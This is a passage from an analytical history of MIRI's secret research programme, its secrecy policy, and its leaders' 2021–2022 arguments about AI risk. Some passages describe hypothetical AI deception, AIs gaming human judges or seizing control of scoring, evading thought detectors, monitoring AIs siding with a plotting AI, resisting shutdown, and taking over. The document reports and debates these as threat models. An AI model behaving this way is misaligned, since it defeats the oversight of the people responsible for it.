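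The remaining theme was to experiment on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had previously put into a computer environment. Soares didn't name the problems, but he told applicants that the research might shed light on whether there is a "loophole-free way" to limit the amount of optimisation inside an optimiser. Such a method would help with Yudkowsky's problem of getting a Task AGI not to try too hard, because its makers could cap how hard it searched for a plan and know that no part of it was exceeding the cap.

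MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. A Haskell program consists mainly of functions whose results depend only on their inputs. Before the program runs, a compiler checks that its parts have compatible types. For example, it rejects a program that gives text to a function that takes a number.

Type theory is the mathematics behind such checks, and it allows types that are much more specific than "number" or "text". Suppose a function joins a list of *m* items to a list of *n* items. In a language with dependent types, the function's type can specify that the result has exactly *m* + *n* items. If the function drops an item, the program will not compile. A program that passes the check is in effect a proof that the function meets that specification.

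This resembles the proofs Yudkowsky had wanted for a self-modifying AI and has the same limitation, because a compiler can only check what somebody has managed to state. Theory and engineering therefore had to advance together. Soares told applicants they would get clear feedback from questions such as "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?"

In November 2018, MIRI (2018) announced that Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer, had joined the staff. Kmett aimed to create fast programming languages that also support strong guarantees about what a program will do. According to MIRI (2019), Soares thought this very ambitious. Kmett also contributed to MIRI's other engineering projects and helped recruit people he knew from the Haskell world.

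MIRI published few other details of this work because it had decided to keep most of its research internal, partly because it feared helping others build AGI sooner. Its reports from 2017 to 2020 contain no design for the new kind of optimisation, no code and no experimental results.

### Staff and money

MIRI put a lot of effort into recruiting. It ran eight all-expenses-paid, 4.5-day workshops for programmers in 2018 and eight more in 2019. In a summer update, MIRI (2018) announced two engineers as new research staff: Buck Shlegeris, the first employee of the start-up Triplebyte, and Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had worked on self-driving cars and came through one of the workshops. By November 2018 the research team had grown by only two. A year later it had grown by eight, and a ninth person was due in February 2020, which would bring the team to 20. MIRI had narrowly missed its goal of ten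 and planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

Spending rose faster than MIRI had forecast:

| Year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million | About $2.1 million |
| 2018 | $2.8 million | Just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $3.5 million, later raised to $4.8 million | About $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | Slightly above $7.4 million |

MIRI (2020) estimated the last figure in December of that year. MIRI (2024) put the total at $7.7 million, the highest for any year from 2019 to 2023. Some of the increase had little to do with research. In 2018 a new office cost about $300,000 more than planned, and in 2020 most of the overrun went on moving staff out of Berkeley and other precautions against COVID-19.

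By 2020, Open Philanthropy had become by far MIRI's largest funder, though its advisers had been doubtful about MIRI's mathematics four years earlier. It gave $4.38 million that year, more than two-thirds of what MIRI had received by December. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, gave $903,000, and other donors gave about $1.1 million.

These sums covered the whole institute, and not everyone worked on the new programme. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski continued with agent foundations. Their *Embedded Agency* (2018) presents the field's open problems as parts of one difficulty, which is that nobody knows how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is itself part of the world. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, worked on aligning systems trained by machine learning. He had just co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which examines what happens if training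 produces a system that is itself an optimiser with its own goal. Most of the research MIRI published in these years came from work outside the new programme.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In late 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some at MIRI hoped it might lead to a way of tackling all the basic problems of aligning a limited AI.

The following May, MIRI described its progress in 2018 as "steady and significant" but considerably slower than it would have liked. It attributed the slow pace partly to the usual difficulties of developing software.

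In December 2019, Soares again reported "a sense of steady progress". He and his colleagues would get stuck on something, stare at it for hours, and realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. For example, they might notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all called for order theory, the mathematics of what comes before what. He felt less confused each week. But he was disappointed at how much time he had spent sorting out his own ideas, and he had expected more exciting results by then. He still thought they would come "reasonably soon".

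Feeling less confused is weak evidence of progress, because researchers can also feel that way when they are growing comfortable with a framework that leads nowhere. MIRI had a better check on its public research, where it published forecasts of the year's progress in each area and later scored the results from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). In 2018, three of the five areas scored lower than forecast and none scored higher. MIRI warned against judging its overall progress by these scores, since it had kept more of its work private than Garrabrant had expected when he made the forecasts. It gave no such scores for the new programme.

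When the pandemic began, many of the researchers moved to rural areas and lived and worked together in small groups. MIRI found that this led to quicker experiments and changes of direction, the biggest of which was to give up on the 2017 programme as its main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported "less concrete progress than we expected". Soares was blunter in the accompanying strategy update, writing that the project had "at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep concentrating on it.

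When MIRI called the push a failure, it was making a judgement about where to spend time. Soares did not report a proof that the approach was impossible or a decisive experiment against it. In 2017, MIRI had warned its donors that most of what it tried would not work.

### What went wrong

Soares was unsure why the research push failed. He thought that MIRI might have carried out the work badly, that the problem might be very hard, or that the theory behind the project might be wrong. The cause matters for any new attempt, because a better team could fix the execution and more time might overcome the difficulty, but neither would fix a wrong theory.

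There is some evidence that MIRI had trouble carrying out its projects. The software was delayed, and in an announcement (MIRI, 2021) Soares called the capacity to carry out projects "the current limiting bottleneck on MIRI". Yudkowsky had several ideas that Soares thought worth pursuing, but MIRI lacked people who could understand one of them and lead a project on it without constant correction from Yudkowsky. Soares was describing late 2021, when the shortage may have been worse because of the previous year's departures.

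The problem was also very hard. A whole field took decades to turn gradient descent into a general method for building AI. MIRI had about three years and a research team that never grew much beyond twenty people, some of whom worked on other things.

As for the theory, any search powerful enough to replace gradient descent may produce results too complicated for people to follow, in which case the project was hopeless from the start. Many at MIRI, including Soares, did not believe this. They still had some hope in the theory and thought they might rescue the project by finding and correcting mistakes in how they had approached the research. Outsiders can't tell whether this hope was justified, since they have never seen the theory. All three causes could have contributed, and each would look like slow progress to outsiders.

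Soares gave another reason for stopping, which applies whatever caused the failure. If AGI is fifteen years away and the programme needs thirty, its results will arrive too late to matter, even if the theory is sound and the team is excellent. Shorter timelines had also been a reason for starting the programme in 2017.

The argument is strongest when there is a quicker alternative, and MIRI had none. Its leaders were as pessimistic as before about most of other researchers' alignment proposals, and they were still "searching for plans". But if they were right that the programme had almost no chance of finishing in time, even an open-ended search was a better use of their effort.

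The failure left a large gap in MIRI's 2017 strategy, because its own best attempt to find an understandable approach to AGI had not worked in time. Someone else might still find one, but the leading companies were all making progress with gradient descent and had little reason to look for a replacement.

In 2022, Rob Bensinger gave much the same account as Soares. MIRI had gone "all-in" on the programme, then concluded that it was moving too slowly to offer significant hope. He thought it might still offer a "tiny scrap of hope", which was enough for MIRI to fund an idea but not to organise the institute around it. No other idea had been promising enough for that either, so MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment.

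In 2025 another employee, speaking personally, called the research push "absolutely the right bet" and said that it had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee dated it to 2020 and 2021 but apparently meant the same programme, an ambitious project involving many people and based on a speculative idea. Whether the bet was right despite its failure depends on how promising the idea looked in 2017, which outsiders cannot check. They can see that MIRI was too optimistic about the timing, since Soares still expected exciting results soon only a year before he gave up.

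### After the programme

Some staff left at the end of 2020 because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them best. Others tried to rescue parts of the programme or explored new ideas. By the end of 2022 MIRI had 11 people on its payroll, according to the forum post *What is MIRI currently doing*. That figure may leave out contractors, but it is well below the 20 researchers, not counting other staff, that MIRI had expected to have in early 2020. Spending fell less sharply, to $5.4 million in 2022.

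In its 2024 retrospective, MIRI says it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans. It continued to support agent foundations, without trying to enlarge the team, and gave some support to what remained of the 2017 programme. It also helped set up a shared workspace for other organisations, including the AI safety group Redwood Research. Yudkowsky and Soares spent much of their time explaining their views to other researchers. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced the release of lightly edited chat logs in which Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and others.

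The most concrete new research was the Visible Thoughts Project, which MIRI announced in November 2021. It aimed to find out whether training a language model to write down its thoughts would make it easier to understand. The researchers chose text adventure games, in which a player types an action and the model describes what happens next. They wanted human authors to write such games and record their thoughts at each step.

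In MIRI's sample, the player is a new student at a magical academy who hears a shout when arriving at the dining hall for breakfast. According to the author's notes, which the player doesn't see, the shout came from Morven, a fire mage who is attacking a zombie, and the player's roommate recognises Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate only says that it sounded like Morven and hopes that nobody is about to set the academy on fire.

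MIRI planned to train a model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to predict the author's next thought from the story so far, and then to predict the next passage from the story and that thought. If this worked, an untrained reader could use the thoughts to guess where the story was going, and someone who disliked the plot could change it by editing the thoughts.

MIRI wanted about 100 games of 1,000 steps each. At roughly 300 words a step, this came to 30 million words, or around twenty years of work for one writer. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games and $1 million for a further hundred. It had tried to run the project privately in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. It also intended the prizes to attract a capable manager, whom it would probably have offered a job.

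The project was far from what MIRI had aimed for in 2017. It relied on gradient descent and left the inside of the model as opaque as before, so the written thoughts might not have matched the process that produced the story. Soares had little hope for alignment plans that depend on AIs having readable thoughts, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about how far existing models could go in that direction. AI companies later got their models to write out long chains of reasoning without such a collection, largely by rewarding them for solving problems whose answers could be checked.

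In March 2023 MIRI replaced the $20,000 prizes with a rate of $10 a step, which halved the payment for a full-length game. It closed the project in May 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that its leaders were by then pessimistic about humanity's ability to solve the alignment problem.

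## Why did MIRI keep its research secret, and what did that cost?

In November 2018, MIRI announced that its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares said that most of what MIRI's researchers discovered would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release results only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. Some work stayed public, including agent foundations papers by Garrabrant and Demski. Soares warned that the rest could face very long delays.

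MIRI was already cautious about publishing before 2018. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that it "tried paranoidly" to check that logical induction wasn't dangerous before publishing it, although the result involved no practical engineering. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer of AI safety charities, knew of something that MIRI had decided as early as 2010 not to publish. The 2018 policy made secrecy the default, so researchers now needed a reason to publish a result rather than a reason to withhold it.

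### The case for secrecy

Soares worried that a theory of how to build alignable AI might also help people build AI faster. He compared two older discoveries to show why this was hard to predict.

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers off, and the errors can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic instead keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number. If one number is between 1.41 and 1.42 and another is between 3.1 and 3.2, their product must be between 4.371 and 4.544. This makes the answer more trustworthy, but it doesn't speed up the huge multiplications that neural networks require. If MIRI's insights were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible.

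Researchers relied on probability theory to develop machine learning, even though the theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself and an engineer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. Soares didn't know whether MIRI's insights would be like this, but if they were, publishing them might bring AGI closer in ways that nobody could foresee.

The worry that MIRI's ideas would speed up AI was reasonable, since the programme hoped to replace gradient descent, and any method that general would interest everyone who builds AI. But the sooner MIRI expected AGI, the weaker this argument for secrecy was. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already close to AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to speed anything up. Still, he said people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it arrived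 soon.

He gave three other reasons:

- **Freedom to think.** Researchers who expected to publish tended to flinch away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. When MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. The policy also let them share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to release.
- **Time.** Explaining half-formed ideas to a wide audience is slow work. Soares pointed to start-up founders who found it easier to concentrate before their companies went public with a product.
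- **Little use to others.** AI engineers had no use for logical induction, and Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood their purpose. Faraday, he argued, had no need to press his journals on anyone, because he could wait until somebody had condensed them.

The evidence that secrecy helped researchers think more freely came from their own reports. The effect is plausible, and a reader of the announcement recognised it from work on biological threats. The argument from Faraday counts against the policy, because Maxwell could condense Faraday's work only after reading it. If Faraday had kept the work internal until it was clear, Maxwell would have had to join his laboratory to read it.

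### Recruits, other researchers and feedback

MIRI predicted that secrecy would have five drawbacks. It would have more trouble attracting and evaluating researchers, do less to speed up other people's work, get less feedback, find it harder to raise money, and have the social and practical burden of keeping secrets. Soares promised to work hard on the recruiting problem and was not very worried about the effect on other people's work. He expected MIRI to feel the full effect of the other three.

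MIRI did recruit people, but it took a lot of effort. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris describes teaching at MIRI's workshops, doing most of its technical interviews for engineers and managing a programme that paid people to study machine learning for three months. Shlegeris also led a road trip along the East Coast to meet readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, and did all this in addition to secret research.

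Secrecy may also have hurt recruiting over time. A reader of the 2018 announcement pointed out that someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to prepare by reading its current work, and that even rough notes would help. Secrecy can't have helped with MIRI's shortage of project leaders either, since outsiders couldn't practise on its ideas or show that they understood them, though potential leaders were rare before the policy too.

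The harm to other researchers is harder to measure. Another reader, who was planning a dissertation on low-impact and corrigible AI, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. If the secret programme found little, there was not much to duplicate. But outsiders also had no record of its failed approaches, which could have saved them from trying the same things.

Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, doubted that MIRI would lose much feedback by keeping its research secret. Most of academia and industry had ignored its public work. Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong had engaged with it, but Christiano and Dai had mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed, and Pace thought they probably couldn't have proved that the new work would fail.

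I think this sets the bar too high. Feedback doesn't have to be a proof to be useful, and doubts from two of the few people able to follow the work deserve some weight. For example, outside critics might have asked what use the new programme would be if deep learning reached AGI first, as Open Philanthropy's advisers had asked about agent foundations in 2016.

### Working under secrecy

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, gave the best-known account of the burden on staff. She left before MIRI announced the policy, so she describes the secrecy that preceded it.

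*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes how many of Taylor's colleagues had secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organisation that MIRI had spun off.) By her account, researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might then have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were to tell an executive about their work, and the executive would connect people with similar projects. She also says that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, arguing that open discussion of the subject could make it come sooner.

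Her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), identifies the executive as Soares and argues that MIRI put secrecy ahead of doing research at a decent pace. That would be a losing strategy for a group that needed to solve alignment before others built AGI. Soares, however, had expected the 2018 policy to speed research up considerably.

Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017. She believes the secrecy contributed to it, because at work she was thinking about terrifying possibilities that she felt unable to discuss. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander put more weight on the influence of a different social circle, and Taylor disputed this. Their exchange doesn't establish what caused her illness.

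Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood on several points and that the two had regularly miscommunicated. He later gave a different history of the rule about not asking. As he recalled it, researchers themselves had wanted to do some closed work, then argued at length about what should be private, including whether a project could hide its members' names. To get them back to their research, he told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble". Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the rule from above at a meeting and objecting to it. She thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards, and acknowledged that not everyone remembered it.

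In both accounts, MIRI's researchers kept some projects secret from one another and Soares acted as a go-between. The accounts differ on whether this arrangement was an order or an offer of help.

The rule still troubled some readers. Kosoy, whose research was part of MIRI's public output, found the internal secrecy the most concerning part of Taylor's account and called it "very extreme". Another reader could see why MIRI would keep ideas about building AGI off the internet, but not why it would keep them from colleagues who understood the danger. A friend of Taylor's had compared the rule to the way cults isolate their members. One critic of her account rejected the comparison because cults stop people from discussing how the group treats them, whereas MIRI's rule was about research.

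The announced policy may have improved things inside MIRI. Soares presented it as a way for colleagues to share ideas before anyone had judged whether the ideas were dangerous, which is hard if they can't ask each other what they're working on. Taylor's account is therefore weak evidence about what MIRI was like after 2018. But another former MIRI researcher, who agrees that some work should be secret, later wrote that they came away somewhat burned out on working that way.

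### Paying for work that nobody could check

Larks had donated to MIRI for many years and considered its work groundbreaking. In December 2018 Larks decided not to give that year, mainly because of MIRI's lack of disclosure and partly because of its large budget and reserves. Without seeing the work, a donor couldn't tell whether MIRI's researchers were hiding important and dangerous discoveries, had nothing worth publishing, or were enjoying the feeling of having exciting secrets, even though MIRI's staff had been generous with their time in trying to explain the work.

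Larks also saw that refusing to fund secret research pushes researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to get money. One solution would be for a few large donors to read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. Larks wrote that if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not made it public.

The predicted funding problem did not arrive, although MIRI lost at least one loyal donor. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, gave more than before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2.65 million over two years, first awarded three months after the announcement. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $7.7 million over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received. MIRI (2020) calculated that this and the remainder of the earlier grant would cover about 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021, leaving it in an "unexpectedly good position to grow".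 A smaller funder, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected, but MIRI did not connect the shortfall with secrecy.

These grants don't show that anyone had checked the secret research. Open Philanthropy had commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers in 2016, but in 2019 and 2020 it set the amounts by combining the judgments of a committee, and wrote only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before. Its write-ups don't assess any undisclosed work. Committee members may have known more than they published, but smaller donors could not rely on that.

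Pace trusted MIRI more than Larks did. He had thought the policy sensible for a group that wanted to concentrate on research, though very bad for outreach and for building the field. A year later, replying to another of Larks's reviews, he wrote that he wasn't worried about MIRI abusing its secrecy. MIRI had just told donors that its progress was slower than it had hoped, and he thought an organisation trying to impress them would have said that everything was fine. He had also wasted a lot of time on MIRI's earlier papers before Garrabrant and Demski explained the ideas clearly, so he didn't mind waiting for the next good explanation.

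Pace relied on MIRI's annual reports to keep him from being "unpleasantly blindsided" by the news that its researchers had been losing faith in the work for years. About a year later, Soares announced that the programme had largely failed. Soares seems to have sincerely expected exciting results in 2019, so the failure doesn't mean that MIRI had misled anyone. But it does show that an honest progress report is of little use when the people writing it are too optimistic and nobody else can look at the work.

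Taylor describes a deeper version of the problem. MIRI asked staff and donors for a great deal because of what it said its research might achieve, but it withheld the information they needed to judge this, saying it was dangerous. It withheld the evidence of the danger for the same reason, so supporters could only trust the leaders' judgement. Any organisation with a truly dangerous secret would face the same difficulty, so this doesn't prove that MIRI was wrong to be secretive. But MIRI could have let a few trusted outsiders read the work and report whether the secrecy was justified, as Larks had suggested for donors.

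### Did secrecy cause the failure?

Secrecy could have worsened MIRI's trouble carrying out projects by making it harder to find people to lead them. It could also have let a mistake in the theory last longer, because fewer people could notice it.

Still, secrecy is unlikely to be the main reason the programme failed. MIRI worked openly on agent foundations and also left most of its central problems unsolved, and the secret programme attempted something at least as ambitious in about three years. Secrecy might have deprived MIRI of a chance to stop sooner or change direction, but it is hard to see how publishing early drafts would have produced a replacement for gradient descent by 2020.

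Secrecy makes it much harder for outsiders to find out what went wrong. When MIRI announced the failure, it released none of the technical work that might help them choose between the possible causes. Some of its researchers still hoped to rescue parts of the programme, so they may have thought releasing the work was as dangerous as before. But the case for secrecy had weakened. A theory that had largely failed was less likely to speed up AI than a successful one, the researchers behind it no longer needed the same protection from distraction, and others could have learned from their mistakes.

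## What did MIRI's leaders argue in 2021 and 2022, and how strong are the arguments?

MIRI kept its failed research private, but its leaders publicly explained why they expected other people's alignment research to fail too. Yudkowsky and Soares produced four especially pessimistic texts between November 2021 and July 2022. By then they had given up on the 2017 programme and had no replacement for it.

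### The four texts

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests in an online chat. MIRI published an edited transcript in November that kept most of the guests anonymous. One guest asked what he would have alignment researchers work on if he could choose. His first reply was "I don't know." He saw no way out through hard work alone and thought people should prepare for a "miracle", meaning a welcome surprise that showed part of his picture of the world was wrong.

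Another guest asked whether the main trouble was technical or political. Yudkowsky said it was technical. He argued that even if the leading companies cooperated perfectly, somebody else would build AGI three months or two years after them, and the leading companies couldn't align their own AGI well enough in that time to prevent it. The guest replied that this still sounded like a coordination failure, since humanity could agree not to build AGI at all. Yudkowsky said he had left that possibility out because "Earth was never going to go down that route."

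On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted an essay whose title described "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes its opening claim that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Yudkowsky proposed that people should try to make humanity's end more dignified. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, in a passage reproduced in Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds is worth one bit of dignity. Raising *p* from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%. Both changes earn one bit, although the first adds about 17 percentage points to the probability of survival and the second adds only 0.1. This makes sense if survival needs many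 separate efforts that each multiply the odds. It also gives people a reason to keep working when no single effort will noticeably change the outcome.

Yudkowsky's pessimism in the essay was sincere. He and Soares endorsed a colleague's explanation that the only jokes were the title and the answer to the last question, which half pretended that the rest was an April Fool's prank. But MIRI had not adopted "death with dignity" as a policy or stopped trying to reduce the risk, and not all of its researchers agreed with Yudkowsky. In a survey about a year earlier, five of them gave estimates ranging from 66% to 98% for the chance that AI would ruin much of the future's value by not doing what its operators intended. Some readers shared Yudkowsky's forecast but disliked the slogan. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls it demotivating and suggests "playing to your outs" instead,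 a card player's phrase for planning around whichever cards could still win the game.

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), subtitled "A List of Lethalities", was published that June and is the longest of the four. It sets a low standard for success. Yudkowsky would accept any AGI that could perform a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A pivotal act is an action large enough to stop others from building a misaligned superintelligence. He thinks alignment is possible, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

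Yudkowsky compares the missing textbook to a small discovery in machine learning. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated function, the sigmoid, to turn each unit's input into its output, and it worked badly in networks with many layers. Deep networks became much easier to train when researchers replaced it with max(*x*, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Alignment may have solutions as simple as that, but he expected people to face the first dangerous AI with complicated methods that work badly, as the sigmoid did.

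Later in June, *A central AI alignment problem* described the difficulty Soares considered most neglected, which he named the "sharp left turn". In a July follow-up, he reviewed other researchers' plans and concluded that most of them avoided it. Contrary to what people usually assumed, he thought alignment was about as hard as other scientific problems that humanity has solved. He was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the hard parts, and he predicted "death by problem not assailed".

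These texts give the personal opinions of Yudkowsky and Soares, and none is a formal statement by MIRI. The institute published the chat, but the opinions in it are Yudkowsky's. He and Soares wrote the others in the first person, and Soares often adds phrases such as "according to me". In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky speaks for the institute mainly where he reports that MIRI tried and failed to design an agent that would let people shut it down. MIRI's researchers were also free to choose their own directions without either man's approval. Still, Soares ran the institute and Yudkowsky was its main thinker, so their opinions strongly influenced what it did next. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the extinction risk that appeared on its website in 2025, is closer to an official position.

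### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky says most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". His argument is roughly this:

1. Some future AIs will be able to kill everyone, and will do so if they are misaligned.
2. Nobody will be left afterwards to correct the mistake.
3. Developers can therefore test their methods safely only on weaker AIs.
4. Methods that work on weaker AIs may well fail on stronger ones.
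5. So alignment has to work the first time anyone runs an AI that dangerous, with methods nobody has tested in those conditions.

Step 4 is the least obvious. Yudkowsky's main reason for it is that some problems appear only once an AI is capable enough. For example, an AI can't seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it has a real chance of winning. Developers could give a weaker AI a fake opportunity to do so and train it not to take it, but he expects this to produce shallow fixes that fail in a much smarter AI.

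Deception is another of these problems, and Yudkowsky uses it to make a rough estimate. If someone listed all the alignment problems of superintelligence in the order they will first appear, they might guess, knowing nothing else, that deception comes about halfway down. Half of the problems would then appear only after AIs had started to hide their faults. The estimate depends entirely on the guess about where deception belongs, and he offers no evidence for that guess.

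Paul Christiano replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, and that dangerous AIs might exist before there is any consensus that they are dangerous. He also accepts that the first critical try has to succeed. But he rejects the idea that researchers can't learn from failure before then. He argues that they can produce deception and similar faults in weaker AIs and find out by ordinary trial and error which remedies work.

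Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), part of MIRI's public campaign. They divide history into "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it is strong enough. One of the sharpest replies was an essay by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The LessWrong user S.K. reposted the essay with objections between the paragraphs.

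Mechanize sees no sharp line between the time before AIs could take over the world and the time after. Microsoft, for example, would be hard for anyone to shut down, but it can't take over the world. Mechanize argues that if AIs pass through a similar middle stage, people will be able to see them resist control in some circumstances and correct the problem before they can resist in all. Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered a version of this argument with a story about enslaved dragons. However slowly the dragons grow up, they will one day be strong enough to act together and kill their owners. Mechanize objects that nobody knows whether growing up slowly would help to tame dragons, because dragons don't exist.

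Kraus also doubts the clean break, and questions the first step of the argument because a superhuman AI might lose. Tighter security could stop it from stealing a copy of itself, and many cheaper AIs could read everything it writes and watch for signs of plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the watching AIs to side with it, which assumes that nobody will have aligned them either.

The speed of AI progress matters a great deal here, and neither side has been consistently right about it. Christiano has long predicted a gradual takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. A commenter in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* rates Christiano's forecasts slightly above Yudkowsky's overall, but reports that Christiano has lowered his probability for that prediction to about 40% and recalls that he lost a bet about AI at the International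 Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had moved toward the gradual view, admitting in the 2021 chat that AI might stay at an interesting level below superintelligence for a while, because developers could reach that level just by using more computing power. He wasn't sure this would help. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* combines the two views, describing steady improvement until an AI can do research by itself and then a jump.

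If we accept the first two steps, it is hard to deny that some first attempt has to go well. The disagreement is about how much people will have learned from earlier attempts by then. If progress is gradual, Christiano's answer is good, but only if developers stop when an experiment goes badly. A company a few months ahead of its rivals might learn that its methods are failing and continue anyway.

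### Why not use a weaker AI?

The obvious way to avoid the first critical try is never to make it. Yudkowsky's next argument is meant to show that somebody has to:

1. Soon after one group can build a dangerous AGI, several others will be able to.
2. At least one of them will be careless enough to destroy the world.
3. So the first group has to use its AI to stop the others.
4. People can't stop them unaided, so the AI has to find a plan that people could not have found.
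5. People can't reliably check such a plan.
6. So the AI has to be trustworthy in itself, and can't be safe just because it is weak or closely supervised.

Restraint by the leaders would not be enough. In the chat, Yudkowsky imagined three groups behaving responsibly and the fourth ending the world. *AGI Ruin* assumes that five more groups will have the ability within two years of the first. If each of the six independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With twenty groups, it is 12%.

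He compares weak AIs to a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop the next company from building a dangerous AI. His usual example of an act that would be enough is destroying all the world's GPUs. He says he doesn't recommend this and uses it only as a mild overestimate of the power required.

The guests in the chat tried to find a way round this. One suggested giving AIs only well-defined problems and letting them act only when a person understood why the action was good. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be safe, but thought nothing an AI could do under those conditions would save the world. People can judge a picture of a cat, but they can't look at a DNA sequence and foresee everything the resulting protein will do. He didn't think people could rely on the AI's explanation of a protein design either, because an untrustworthy superintelligence could write one that fooled or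 manipulated its readers. They would need some reason to trust the AI before reading it. The guest then proposed building up to the design in small, checkable steps, using AI to speed up each one. Yudkowsky thought this would work about fifty years too late, because somebody would steal the code of a faster project and run it.

Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided because aligned AIs could lower the risk in many less dramatic ways, such as doing alignment research or demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. He also thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident that people couldn't check the AIs' research, since in nearly every field it is much easier to recognise a good answer than to come up with one. Kraus considers help from AI the best reason for optimism, and finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to have useful ideas about alignment and well-behaved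 enough not to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that an AI able to solve the problem alone would already be too dangerous to trust. In its online supplement, they add that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

Christiano is clearly right about some fields, such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof however devious its author was. Alignment has no such test, and experts who have worked on it for twenty years still disagree about which proposals are good, including the ones discussed here. But much of the work consists of experiments, software and measurements that people can check, so an AI could speed these up without anyone having to trust its claims about the whole solution.

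Steps 2 and 4 also leave out governments. The six groups would not decide independently if a law bound them all, and people can make such a law without AI. *AGI Ruin* mentions this exception but does not explore it. Yudkowsky writes that restraint only delays disaster unless hardware and software progress both halt completely across the whole Earth. Kraus similarly complains that the book's central story, about an AI called Sable, has no meaningful regulation, and that nobody in it suspects an AI even after Sable starts a plague.

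### Good behaviour and inner goals

The third argument is about how developers make AIs today. Gradient descent adjusts a network until its outputs score well, and Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't determine what the network is trying to achieve:

1. Training rewards outputs, and many different inner goals would lead to the same good outputs during training.
2. Nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into a network, or how to look inside and check which goal is there.
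3. Outside the conditions of training, AIs with different goals will behave differently.
4. So an AI that behaves well in training may have a goal that would be disastrous once it has more power.

Yudkowsky relies most on the evidence of human evolution, which Soares had also used as a warning. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky thinks this is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence, and that humans did not end up with the goal of passing on their genes.

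He adds that an AI that learned exactly the goal it was trained on would be no better. An AI that wanted the highest possible score from its human judges would do best by deceiving them or taking control of the scoring. People also make systematic mistakes as judges, and an AI that learned their judgements perfectly would learn the mistakes too. Training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts has the same weakness, because it rewards bad thoughts that the detector misses as well as harmless ones.

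Critics have mostly attacked the comparison with evolution. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison because developers, unlike nature, can shape the process on purpose. He thinks today's humans might quite plausibly be friendly and obedient if careful people had bred them for those traits, though the method could break down in minds far beyond ours. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer to pause it, run a clever test and make changes.

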